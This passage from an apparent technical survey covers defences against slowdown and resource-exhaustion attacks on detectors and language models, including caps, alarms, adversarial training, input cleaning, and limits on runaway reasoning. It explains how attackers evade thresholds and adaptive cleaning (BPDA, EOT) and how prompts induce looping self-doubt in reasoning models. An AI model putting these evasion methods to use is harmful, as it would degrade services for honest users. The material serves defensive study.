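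Another method, RecurrentDetector, stops a response when the model's internal state nearly repeats an earlier one. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), it needs access to the model's internals and may miss loops whose wording keeps changing.

### Staying under the threshold

An attacker who knows or guesses the threshold can keep each input just below it. The threshold still limits the attacker if crossing it has an immediate effect. If the question-answering service stopped any answer that passed 600 tokens, the attacker's inputs would each take at most about 12 seconds instead of 80. Sponge inputs would then have to make up nearly half of all requests, instead of 4.4%, to make the queue grow. A rate limiter can detect an attack that large much more easily. In the tests on Cloudflare's servers, attackers who slowed down to avoid the alarm were similarly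 limited, and could steal only about one bit of data per hour.

A patient attacker can also shift the baseline gradually. If an attack raises the box count by one every second frame, a moving average with α = 0.1 follows about five boxes behind, and the added boxes alone never push the score above 2, which is below a threshold of 3. After 1,000 frames, or 33 seconds of video, the count has risen from 101 to about 600 boxes without an alarm. Ignoring suspicious frames doesn't prevent this, because the gradual increase doesn't make any single frame look suspicious.

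The remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline, measured during a period the operator trusts, and to raise an alarm when the moving average strays too far from it. A cap also helps, because TrackShield doesn't learn from frames in which a cap removed something, so an attacker can't use them to raise the moving average. Gu and colleagues haven't tested the monitor against an attacker who tries to evade it.

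Alarms should therefore supplement caps. A cap still limits work when an attack evades the monitor. Alarms can also detect problems that separate caps miss, such as excessive total work from one input across all stages or from one account in a day. TrackShield met its deadline on nearly every attacked frame only when it used both.

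## Training models and cleaning inputs to resist slowdown

Caps and alarms limit the harm a sponge input can do without making the model better at handling it. A defender can also retrain the model so that such inputs no longer slow it down, or clean each input before it reaches the model.

### Training on costly inputs

Many slowdown attacks use the same search methods as attacks that cause wrong answers, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out in their survey, and differ mainly in what the search tries to increase. Defenders have borrowed too, from adversarial training, the standard way to make a model resist small malicious changes to its inputs. The training software alters each example to make the model fail, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway. To defend against slowdown, the software looks for changes that make the model do more work, and penalises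 the work as well as the error. In general form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\,y) + \lambda\, C_\theta(x+\delta^*)\big], \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} C_\theta(x+\delta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training input and y for its correct answer. The change to the input is δ, and ε is the largest change allowed. L measures the model's error and C the resources it uses, while λ sets how much accuracy the defender will give up to reduce C. 𝔼 is an average over the training data.

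As in the gradient search for sponge inputs, C has to be a smooth approximation of the model's actual resource use. If each training example requires four search steps, training needs roughly five times as much computation as usual.

### Early-exit image networks

In *A Panda?* (2020), Hong, Kaya and colleagues introduced DeepSloth, the attack on multi-exit networks described earlier, and tested whether adversarial training stops it. They first tried attacks designed to cause wrong answers, but these barely slowed the networks down. Such attacks often make a network confidently wrong, so it stops early. DeepSloth instead pushes every exit's output towards equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes, each gets about 10%, and no exit is confident enough to stop.

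The team measured "efficacy", which is close to 1 if most images leave at the earliest exits and 0 if none leave early. One minus efficacy is roughly the share of the full network's computation that an average image uses. The table shows this share, calculated from the team's results, for one network based on the VGG-16 image classifier.

| Images used to train the exits | Computation, ordinary images | Computation under DeepSloth | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy under DeepSloth |
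|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 23% | 99% | 89% | 13% |
| Wrong-answer attacks | 39% | 67% | 72% | 70% |
| DeepSloth | 26% | 56% | 72% | 67% |
| Both | 39% | 67% | 73% | 70% |

Training the exits on DeepSloth images cut the amplification factor from about 4.3 to 2.2. It also raised the error rate on ordinary images from 11% to 28%, although some of that increase may come from the base network, which the team had already trained against wrong-answer attacks in all three retrained versions. The training taught each exit to answer correctly on attacked images, which also allows the network to stop sooner, and did not include a separate term for computation.

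An early-exit network limits how much computation an attack can cause, because no input can use more than all of its layers. If the device has enough time and energy to run every layer on every image, the defender can accept the extra computation and keep the more accurate network.

The 99% figure also depends on the attacker having the network's weights. A single reusable pattern raised average computation to only about 38% of the full network's, and images made on a different kind of network raised it to about 37%. An operator who can keep the weights secret therefore has less to gain from retraining.

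### Early-exit language models

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is often used to classify text. Early-exit versions place a small classifier after each layer and stop either when one is confident enough or when several in a row agree. *SlowBERT* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) attacked both kinds by adding typos and replacing words with similar ones. In one test on film reviews, the average exit moved from layer 2.3 to layer 10.2 of 12. The attack worked almost as well when the team could see only the model's answers and response times, since a slower response reveals a later exit.

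This search took about 60 queries per sentence, so repeating it for every training example would be very slow. Zhang and colleagues left adversarial training to future work.

*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) introduces WAFFLE, an attack that generates natural-looking text. The paper found that adversarial training was ineffective against WAFFLE and that more complex exit rules were more vulnerable.

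### Object detectors

Retraining has worked best on object detectors. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained three generations of YOLO. These detectors estimate how likely each candidate box is to contain an object, and discard unlikely boxes before non-maximum suppression (NMS). An attack raises the scores of boxes that contain only background, so that NMS has to process many more boxes.

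The ordinary training error of a YOLOv5 detector is the sum of three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

The parts of the loss L measure errors in an object's class, in its position and in the estimate of whether an object is present. The team used the last part, called objectness loss, as a proxy for the amount of computation. Because L already includes objectness loss, training penalises phantom boxes without a separate term for computation.

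They also found that an attacker can create phantoms more easily on background than on top of real objects, so their training masks the real objects and alters mainly the background. This preserved more accuracy than two older forms of adversarial training. On one dataset, the new method lost 4.4 points, while the older ones lost 15.6 and 17.4.

On a Jetson Orin NX, another of Nvidia's small computers, the retrained detector processed 43 frames per second under attack instead of 13. The gain was larger on an older Jetson, where the Overload attack raised YOLOv5s's time per image from 31 to 419 ms and retraining brought it back to 31 ms.

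The table shows how this affected YOLOv5s's accuracy. The scores, out of 100, are mAP50, a standard measure of how well a model finds the right objects in roughly the right places.

| Dataset | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after | Overload attack, before | Overload attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (everyday photographs) | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
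| BDD (driving scenes) | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

The detector lost almost a third of its score on driving scenes, which matters more to someone building a car than the small loss on VOC that the paper's text emphasises.

The method also ties training to the hardware. Suppose NMS takes time aN² + bN for N boxes, where a is the time to compare one pair and b the time to transfer one box between processors. If R is the time left after the rest of the detector has run, the largest affordable number of boxes is

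$$N_{\max} = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 4aR}}{2a}$$

With a = 0.0000001 ms, b = 0.001 ms and R = 20 ms, the limit is 10,000 boxes. (The paper's formula leaves out the −b and subtracts 4aR instead of adding it, which gives no real solution for these numbers.) The training procedure compares this limit with the average number of boxes under attack, which can stay below 10,000 even when some images produce far more.

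Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks, Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload. The retrained detector scored 68.6 on VOC under the weakest version of Overload and 53.3 under the strongest they tried, so even larger changes to the image would probably lower the score further.

### What cleaning removes

Retraining requires access to the model and its training data. A company that bought its model from a supplier may have neither, but it can still process inputs before they reach the model. This processing is meant to destroy the attacker's small changes to an input while keeping the information the model needs.

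| Method | Effect on the attack | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing colour depth | Rounds away small changes in brightness | One simple operation per pixel |
| Median filter | Replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated changes | A small sort per pixel |
| Random resizing and padding | Shifts the pattern out of line with the network's filters | One resize per image |
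| JPEG compression | Rounds away fine detail | Many cameras already do it |
| DefQ | Rounds each frequency according to how an attack alters it | Little, if it replaces the camera's own rounding |
| Diffusion purifier | Adds noise, then redraws the image with an image-generating model | Usually several passes through a large network |

A diffusion purifier may take longer to run than the detector it protects, and its running time counts against the same deadline. EVADE's box counts for the purifier PDM-Pure don't show whether the whole system became faster.

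Coalson and colleagues found that ChatGPT could remove WAFFLE's changes by rewriting the input text. But the BERT model in the SlowBERT study has only 108 million weights, so rewriting every sentence with a large chatbot would take far more computation than the early exits save.

### DefQ

*DefQ* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a cleaning step based on JPEG and designed specifically to counter DeepSloth. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from smooth shading to fine stripes. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, using a table that sets the rounding step.

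To build a new table, the team made DeepSloth versions of ordinary images, measured how much the attack changed the 64 pattern strengths in each block, and averaged the changes over all blocks. Medium-fine patterns changed the most. The team then scaled these averages to get rounding steps between 20 and 60.

Suppose cleaning rounds each strength to the nearest multiple of 40. If the attack changes a strength from 5 to 12, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. But if it changes a strength from 18 to 25, the rounded value jumps from 0 to 40, so cleaning has increased the change from 7 to 40.

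On VGG-16, DefQ cut average computation under the strongest form of DeepSloth from about 98% of the full network to 47%. Without the defence, ordinary images used 22%. Accuracy under attack rose from 13% to 72%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 84% to 82%. That looks like a much better trade-off than adversarial training, which lowered a similar network's accuracy by 17 points.

Qiu and colleagues argue that DefQ adds no computation, because the camera already performs every step of JPEG compression and DefQ changes only the table it uses. They didn't time it on a device. The argument also fails for a web service that accepts uploaded pictures, since the operator doesn't control the camera and would have to run the cleaning on a server.

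The larger gap in these tests is that the attacker who made the DeepSloth images didn't know about DefQ. The team expected that knowing about it wouldn't help an attacker much, because rounding blocks the usual search. They discussed a way around this but didn't test it.

### How an attacker searches through a cleaning step

Most of these attacks follow the gradient of how much computation the model does, but rounding the input hides that gradient. If a cleaning step rounds brightness to the nearest multiple of 8, then 101 and 102 both become 104. The gradient is then zero, so the search has no direction to follow.

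Larger changes to the input do move the output in the same direction, so raising the input from 101 to 109 raises the output from 104 to 112. The attacker can therefore use the real rounding when calculating the model's response, but calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Random cleaning calls for a different method. If the defence resizes each image by an unpredictable amount, a change that works at one size may fail at another. The attacker tries several random versions at each step, averages their gradients and looks for a change that works on most of them. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). With g as the cleaning step, the attacker's goal becomes

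$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[C_\theta(g(x+\delta))\big]$$

This is the original search with the cleaning step inside it, averaged over the defence's random choices.

### Twelve cleaning settings under an adaptive attack

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on the system described earlier, in which a device sends images it is uncertain about to the cloud. The study tried 12 settings across six kinds of cleaning: JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, random noise, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and reduced colour depth combined with a median filter. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

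Without cleaning, the attack sent 99.9% of 1,000 test images to the cloud, up from 46.3%. Against an attacker who ignored the cleaning step, the best setting, strong JPEG compression, lowered this only to 85.6%. When the attacker used BPDA or EOT, the share was at least 99.8% for all 12 cleaning settings.

Reducing colour depth gave the defence little room to remove the attacker's changes. The strongest setting kept 32 brightness levels per colour, about 8 apart, and an attacker who can change a pixel by 8 can always push it to a neighbouring level. The attack was also stronger than it needed to be, since in a separate test without cleaning, changes of half a brightness level sent nearly every image to the cloud.

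Cleaning also lowered the small model's accuracy on ordinary images by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of these images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points. A rise of 7.5 points from 46.3% gives the cloud about 16% more work even when nobody is attacking, which can bring a busy service closer to overload.

Gu and colleagues say their results challenge the DefQ team's expectation that such defences would survive adaptive attacks. They didn't test DefQ's own table, and they used a different system and different images. But DefQ rounds frequencies as JPEG does, and there is no obvious reason a different table would stop BPDA. Until someone tests DefQ against BPDA, a defender should treat it as protection against attackers who don't know it is in use.

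Cleaning can't help if the attacker is free to choose ordinary images, because they contain nothing to remove. Almost half of the unaltered images already went to the cloud, so an attacker who picks eight at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that does.

### When retraining is worth its price

If slowness is the only concern, an admission cap usually takes much less work than retraining. Retraining is easier to justify when the attack also ruins the model's answers, which a cap can't repair. In the YOLO tests, retraining restored much of the detectors' ability to find real objects.

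On the Jetson Orin NX, Overload raised YOLOv8s's time per image only from 18.2 to 21.7 ms, a slowdown that hardly justifies retraining. But the same attack cut the model's score on VOC from 82.5 to 7.7. Retraining raised the score under attack to 66.5, but lowered the score on ordinary images from 82.5 to 72.6.

A defender can refine the calculation by Raff and colleagues here, because these studies measured accuracy both with and without attacks. If q is the share of inputs that are attacks, retraining breaks even when

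$$(1-q) \times \text{loss on ordinary inputs} = q \times \text{gain on attacked inputs}$$

For YOLOv5s under Overload, this formula gives a retraining threshold of about 8% of images on VOC, 21% on COCO and 42% on driving scenes. For the VGG-16 network trained on DeepSloth images, the threshold is 24%. These figures are rough because detection scores don't average exactly and the formula treats a late answer as no worse than a wrong one. A car maker that expects one missed pedestrian under attack to be far worse than several ordinary errors would retrain at a much lower share.

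An operator could also keep both models and switch to the retrained one when an alarm goes off. This would avoid the loss of accuracy most of the time, but an attacker could trigger the alarm to force the switch. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

Neither retraining a model nor cleaning its inputs guarantees an upper limit on computation. In their survey, Gu and colleagues note that most attack studies find inputs that require heavy computation without proving that no input requires more. Training on those inputs prepares a model for the types and strengths of attack that its developers chose. Cleaning changes which inputs trigger heavy computation but doesn't remove that computation from the model. After either defence, a YOLOv5 detector can still pass up to 25,000 boxes to NMS if some image produces them, so it needs a cap on the number of boxes admitted.

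## Stopping runaway generation in language and reasoning models

A language model that never produces its end-of-text marker keeps generating until the surrounding software stops it. An object detector's work, by contrast, is bounded even without a defence, because it can propose only a limited number of boxes.

### Why each token takes another step

A model processes a prompt quickly because all its tokens are available at the start and the processor can work on them in parallel. Generating the answer is slower because each new token depends on the ones before it, so tokens are normally produced one at a time. Some servers predict several tokens ahead and check them together, which reduces the average time per token, but a longer answer still takes more work.

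A long answer also takes up memory. The server stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache to avoid repeating earlier calculations. The cache grows with each token, and the server can't free it until the answer ends.

Suppose the model has the same small chance h of producing the end-of-text marker at every step, and the server stops it after R tokens. The expected length is then

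$$\frac{1-(1-h)^R}{h}$$

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression to derive a lower bound on how long an attacked model will write. If the chance of stopping at each token, h, is 1 in 400 and the token limit, R, is 16,384, the expected length is 400 tokens. An attack that cuts h to 1 in 20,000 raises the expected length to about 11,200. Lowering R to 1,000 limits the output to 1,000 tokens, however small the attack makes h. In a real model, h varies from token to token, but the limit works the same way.

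### Needless reasoning and loops

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* distinguishes two kinds of runaway generation. In "overthinking", the text stays relevant to the question and the model can still stop normally, but it repeatedly checks its answer or explores unnecessary alternatives. In "unbounded drift", the text no longer follows the task, and the model may repeat itself until something stops it. Loops tend to sustain themselves because repeating a phrase makes it more likely to appear again. Some answers start as overthinking and turn into loops.

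Loops are easier to detect. Miao and colleagues used two common tests. One checks whether more than half of the four-token sequences in an answer are repeats, and the other checks whether a standard compression program can shrink the text to less than a tenth of its size. If a model writes the same 20-token sentence 50 times, the answer contains 997 four-token sequences but only 20 different ones, so about 98% are repeats. Neither test detects a model that works through the same problem 50 times in new words.

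Overthinking also happens without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose service suffered disruptions after its January 2025 launch because it drew many users and each request needed a lot of reasoning.

### What each kind of control guarantees

Gu and colleagues rank the available controls by the strength of their guarantee.

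| Control | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hard token limit | No answer exceeds the limit | Cuts off honest answers that need more |
| Statistical stopping rule | A stated risk, such as stopping good reasoning too early, stays below a chosen level | Usually no limit on length, and the guarantee depends on assumptions about the inputs |
| Model trained to reason briefly | Nothing, though answers were shorter in tests | An attack may bring the long answers back |
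| Instruction to be brief | Nothing | The model may ignore it, and a client may be able to remove it |

With a hard limit, the server counts tokens as the model generates them and stops at a fixed number. The count has to include hidden reasoning, which can be much longer than the visible answer. If clients can request their own maximum, the server should apply the lower of the two limits. A hard limit also stops a model that someone has poisoned so that it never ends its answers. Limiting the work of reading the prompt requires a separate limit on input length.

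**Statistical stopping rules** are meant to end reasoning before the limit, once it is sufficient for an answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes their common structure. The software pauses at certain points, and a test estimates whether the reasoning so far is sufficient. If it is, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning phase, and the model answers from what it has.

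Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, built a stopping rule for questions that can't be answered because information is missing. They noticed that models often write phrases such as "impossible to determine" in their reasoning but keep generating.

1. Collect phrases that signal missing information. The team's list has 102.
2. Run the model on n ordinary, answerable questions. Every 250 tokens, divide the number of these phrases so far by the number of tokens so far, and record the highest value for each question.
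3. Choose an acceptable rate α of stopping good reasoning, such as 5%. Sort the n values from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. On live questions, stop when the value exceeds the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest value. If a new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the rule stops at most 5% of answerable questions.

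This guarantee protects honest users from losing their answers, but it does not limit the server's work. An attack that produces endless reasoning without the listed phrases never triggers the rule. Xie and colleagues tested the rules on unanswerable questions but not on attacks. The 5% figure may also not hold if live questions differ from the calibration set, although the team tested such shifts and reports that the rules still seldom stopped good reasoning.

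*Conformal Thinking* (2026) stops generation when the model is confident enough, or when its confidence is rising too slowly to justify more work. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) returns the current answer, or passes the problem to a fallback if it looks unsolvable within the budget.

The checks can take a lot of compute. If the software asks for a 50-token provisional answer after every 250 tokens of reasoning, it adds 20% to the output. It may also have to run the earlier reasoning through the model again if the server hasn't kept it. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) counts these tokens and compares every stopping rule with a fixed token budget that has passed the same statistical test. This is a sensible baseline for defenders too, since a rule that can't beat a fixed budget isn't worth using.

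**Models trained to reason briefly.** CoT-Valve, a method that Gu and colleagues review, trains a small set of extra weights whose strength the operator can adjust to change the length of the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it cut the average from 741 to 225 tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. Clients can't remove this control, though they could remove an instruction in the prompt. But the averages come from ordinary questions, and Gu and colleagues caution that such methods still need testing against attacks.

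**Instructions to be brief.** Concise CoT prompts the model to reason concisely, which shortened responses by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. TALE estimates how many tokens a question needs and puts that number in the prompt. Both save money on benign traffic, but neither can stop a model that exceeds the requested length.

### PD3F: scheduling by cost and raising the chance of stopping

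*PD³F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a scheduler with a soft limit on output length, both based on how much computation each user's earlier requests needed.

When a request finishes, the system records its running time, peak memory, peak processor use, input length and output length. It calculates two scores from these. The consumption score compares the request's time, processor use and output length with the average for honest requests:

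$$I_c = \frac{\lVert (T, G, L_{\text{out}}) \rVert}{\lVert (\bar{T}, \bar{G}, \bar{L}_{\text{out}}) \rVert}$$

The formula adds seconds, percentages and tokens without rescaling them, so the number of tokens usually has the largest effect on the score. If an average request takes 3 seconds at 90% processor use and produces 200 tokens, a request that takes 60 seconds at the same processor use and produces 4,096 tokens scores about 18.7.

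The second score measures how closely the pattern of time, memory, input length and output length resembles that of legitimate requests. It is meant to avoid penalising someone who submits a long document and gets an ordinary answer. The system sets a normal range for each score from past legitimate traffic.

Each user has a separate queue and a reputation, and the server picks the users with the highest reputations for each round. A request with two normal scores raises the user's reputation. If one score is abnormal, the reputation falls slightly, and if both are, it falls in proportion to the consumption score. Waiting users slowly regain lost reputation.

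The reputation also sets a soft limit on the length of the user's next answer:

$$L_u = L_{\min} + \frac{S_u}{S_{\text{start}}}\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

Here S is the user's reputation, and the minimum length is twice the length of the average honest answer. As an invented example, suppose users start at 100 points, the penalty rate is 5, the average honest answer is 200 tokens and the server's maximum is 4,096. An attack with a consumption score of 16 lowers the user's reputation by 5 × 16 = 80 points. With 20 points left, the soft limit is 400 + 0.2 × 3,696 ≈ 1,139 tokens.

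Once an answer passes the soft limit, PD3F makes the model more likely to stop by raising the score of the end-of-text marker. The model scores every possible token before generating each one, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Raising the marker's score from 10 points below the only serious alternative to equal with it increases its probability from about 1 in 22,000 to one in two. PD3F raises the score more as the answer gets longer, and further still if the model repeats itself. In tests with a soft limit of 1,000 tokens, answers produced under attack ended at around that length without being cut off abruptly, as they would be by a hard limit.

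The team tested six open models with ten honest users and, in the main set-up, two attackers. With the defence, honest users in most tests received more than four times as many answers per minute as under first come, first served scheduling, and more than twice as many as when the server took users in turn. Both parts of the defence mattered. When Llama 70B was under an attack called AutoDoS, removing the soft limit raised the total processing time from 18,758 to 67,943 seconds. Replacing the scheduler with simple turn-taking cut honest users' throughput by about two thirds.

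However, the team had the server handle only one request at a time, to make the defence as effective as possible. In that setting, a single attack delays every request behind it under first come, first served scheduling. A real server works on many requests at once, so the scheduler may help less.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PD3F identifies attacks without false alarms, but their detailed results include some. On Mistral 7B, between 4.9% and 6.6% of alarms were false, while on the other models the figure was zero or below 1%. These are shares of alarms, not of honest requests, so they rise as attacks become rarer. If half of the Mistral test requests were attacks, the 4.9% figure means that about 5% of honest requests triggered an alarm. At that rate, if only one request in a hundred were an attack, about 84% of alarms would be false. The consequences are fairly mild, since a false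 alarm lowers a user's priority and shortens their answers but doesn't block the request.

PD3F can also slow a service down when nobody is attacking. With Llama 70B, legitimate requests took a total of 7,916 seconds with PD3F and 4,750 with first-come, first-served scheduling. Three or four of the other models were somewhat faster with PD3F, so the slowdown may be specific to that model or that run. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 4 or 5 percentage points on all three models tested, but with only 100 questions per model, a drop that size could easily be due to chance.

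The larger weakness is that the system scores a request only after the request has finished. A new user starts with a full reputation, which sets the soft limit to the server's maximum. The first attack from every new account therefore runs at full length.

### SHIELD: comparing prompts with known attacks

Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, try to reject attacks before the model starts writing. Each prompt goes through up to three checks and is rejected at the first one it fails.

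1. The system turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with stored attack prompts. It rejects the prompt if the similarity exceeds 0.6. This takes 97 milliseconds.
2. It searches the prompt for pieces of text from the most similar stored attacks, in case someone has buried a known attack in a long, harmless request. This takes 63 milliseconds.
3. A separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, reads the prompt along with the similar attacks from the first step and judges whether the prompt is meant to cause excessive output. This takes 1,600 milliseconds.

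If an attack gets through and the protected model writes far too much, SHIELD tries to improve its defences. A software agent feeds parts of the prompt to an isolated copy of the model until it finds the smallest piece that causes the long output, and adds that piece to the store. If the attack is of a new kind, the agent also writes a description of it. The system then generates many versions of the instructions for the third check and keeps those that classify a set of labelled prompts best.

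The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught (recall) and the share of alarms that were right (precision):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Attack | Type of prompt | Filter for improbable wording | Language model alone | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | Fluent text | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
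| GCG-DoS | Gibberish | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | Mixed | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | Gibberish | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD's clearest advantage is on AutoDoS, whose fluent prompts the wording filter can't recognise. On EOGen, the much simpler wording filter did slightly better.

An F1 score doesn't show how many honest users a system turns away. A score of 95.3 could mean that every alarm is right but the system misses 9% of attacks, or that it catches every attack but 9% of its alarms are wrong. Sivaroopan and colleagues don't give an overall false-alarm rate, but they chose the similarity threshold so that the first check raised no false alarms on 100 validation prompts. Even if all 100 were honest, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and it covers only one of the three checks.

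The third check carries a greater risk for honest users. For AutoDoS, the automatic search selected an instruction to treat any request for seven or more detailed responses as a warning sign. A teacher's request for ten worked examples might fit that description.

The checks also take longest for honest users. SHIELD rejects familiar attacks within 160 milliseconds, but every honest request must pass all three checks before reaching the model, which adds 1.76 seconds. For the question-answering service in the earlier example, this would increase the median response time of 4 seconds by 44%. The operator also has to run a 20-billion-parameter model on every honest request, and that model may need more computation than the one it protects.

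SHIELD's tests didn't include newer attacks on reasoning models, such as ReasoningBomb, which almost always evaded the detectors described earlier. An attacker who knows about SHIELD could keep rewriting a prompt until it passes, although the operator would learn from each prompt that did.

### The Chatter Attack tests

Miao and colleagues add a short text before an ordinary question. They use a computer search to find text that makes the model begin its reasoning with a phrase of self-doubt and keep returning to that phrase, so that the model reconsiders its answer over and over. One version of the search needs the model's weights, and another works without them.

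The first set of tests used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 100 problems from GSM8K, with a hard limit of 16,384 tokens. The defences tested were PD3F and two brevity instructions, CCoT and Chain of Draft.

| Condition | Average output, in tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424 | 99.4% |
| Attack, no defence | 13,346 | 70.4% |
| Attack, CCoT | 7,809 | 25.3% |
| Attack, PD3F | 6,698 | 55.9% |
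| Attack, Chain of Draft | 5,088 | 34.6% |

The three defences cut the output by 41% to 62%, but it was still 12 to 18 times the normal length. The margins of error overlap, so their ranking is uncertain. All three lowered accuracy under attack. The team didn't test them on unattacked questions in this experiment, so the results don't show how the defences would affect honest users.

The 31.5-fold increase without a defence is the largest of any model and dataset tested. On the same problems, output rose 3.3-fold on QwQ-32B and 7.8-fold on gpt-oss-20b. The increase also depends on the token limit. A limit of 2,048 tokens would have capped the rise in the 7-billion-parameter model's average output on these problems at 4.8-fold under any attack.

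The second set of tests simulated a service running the same model. A request arrived every 2 to 4 seconds for 50 minutes, and one in ten used the version of the attack that doesn't need the model's weights.

| Condition | Requests in progress | Cache in use | Wait for first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% | 22 ms | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 17.3% | 40 ms | 60.3 |
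| Output limit of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 3.0% | 30 ms | 71.3 |
| Reasoning monitor | 6.2 | 5.9% | 31 ms | 67.5 |
| Loop detection | 9.1 | 9.2% | 40 ms | 58.6 |
| Filter for improbable wording | 11.0 | 11.3% | 39 ms | 58.8 |
| Early termination | 26.0 | 43.8% | 68 ms | 44.2 |

By Little's law, a standard result from queueing theory, the average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request takes. With one arrival every 3 seconds, 2.2 requests in progress means about 6.6 seconds per request. Under the 8,192-token output limit, an attack can last at most 8,192 / 71.3 = 115 seconds. If honest requests take 7 seconds and 10% of requests are attacks, the average is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 115 = 17.8 seconds, which gives 5.9 requests in progress, close to the 6.2 measured. The same calculation for a limit of 2,048 tokens gives about 3. The output limit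 therefore worked as intended, but it was set too high to bring the service back to normal.

The reasoning monitor used a language model to judge whether each finished chain of reasoning was excessive, and blocked an account for ten minutes after three such findings. It performed as well as the output limit on requests in progress, but left about twice as much of the cache in use. It missed up to 65.6% of attacks, because the long reasoning they cause looks much like long reasoning on legitimate requests. An attack had already used 10,000 to 15,000 tokens by the time the monitor judged it.

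Loop detection caught fewer than 5% of attacks because the model kept rephrasing its doubts, so the system blocked only three accounts. If the attacker spread its requests evenly over its 20 accounts, those blocks removed about 3% of the attack, which can't explain the fall from 17.4 to 9.1 requests in progress. Variation between runs may account for much of the fall. The team reports a single figure for each condition, and each run contained only about 100 attacks. The results for the two monitors are therefore much weaker evidence than the result for the output limit, which agrees with the arithmetic.

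Early termination, which was meant to stop answers that were too long or contained too many signs of self-doubt, made the service slower. Miao and colleagues attribute this to new attacks using up the capacity it freed. But requests arrived at a fixed rate, so stopping some of them early should have reduced the number in progress. A fault in the implementation or an unusual run seems at least as likely, and the result is a poor reason to reject early termination in general. Limits on requests per user had almost no effect, because the attack doesn't need many requests.

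### Honest questions that need long answers

The simulated service's honest users sent only light requests, so the test couldn't measure how many legitimate answers a limit would cut off. Gu and colleagues point out that a limit mostly affects difficult but valid questions. Competition mathematics problems took an average of 12,662 tokens in the ReasoningBomb tests, so a limit of 8,192 would probably have cut off many of those answers. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the user may wait several minutes, pay for thousands of tokens and receive no answer.

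The output length needed for ordinary questions also varies widely between tasks. Miao and colleagues measured the average output length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, on four sets of unaltered questions.

| Task | Ordinary output, in tokens | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 240 | 2,860 |
| Practical office work (GDPval) | 1,888 | 5,703 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 3,267 | 10,577 |
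| Computing tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 5,980 | 15,316 |

A limit of 2,860 tokens would not stop the average attack on grade-school mathematics, but would cut off the average terminal task. An adaptive budget avoids this by setting each request's limit according to its difficulty. If the server allowed 1,000 tokens for simple arithmetic and 12,000 for terminal tasks, attacks on arithmetic questions could reach at most about 4 times the average length, while most terminal tasks would probably still finish.

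The server has to enforce the budget itself, because the model may not follow a limit stated in the prompt. The server also has to estimate each question's difficulty, and an attacker can try to make an easy question look hard, so any single request can still use the highest budget. Sending requests with large budgets to their own group of machines can limit the damage, because an attack then delays other long requests but not short ones. Gu and colleagues describe a system that routes requests this way, by estimated token budget. Its purpose is to save capacity, since a server that prepares for the longest possible answer every time can handle only a fraction as many requests at once.

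The operator can also reserve part of the token budget for the answer. With a total of 4,500 tokens, the server could end the reasoning after 4,000 and leave 500 for the model's best answer so far. That answer may be wrong, so the service should tell the user that the reasoning was incomplete and offer a slower option with a higher limit.

### Setting the limits in practice

An operator who runs a model on their own servers can enforce all of this directly. Miao and colleagues used vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, and reduced each request's maximum output to 8,192 tokens when the request arrived.

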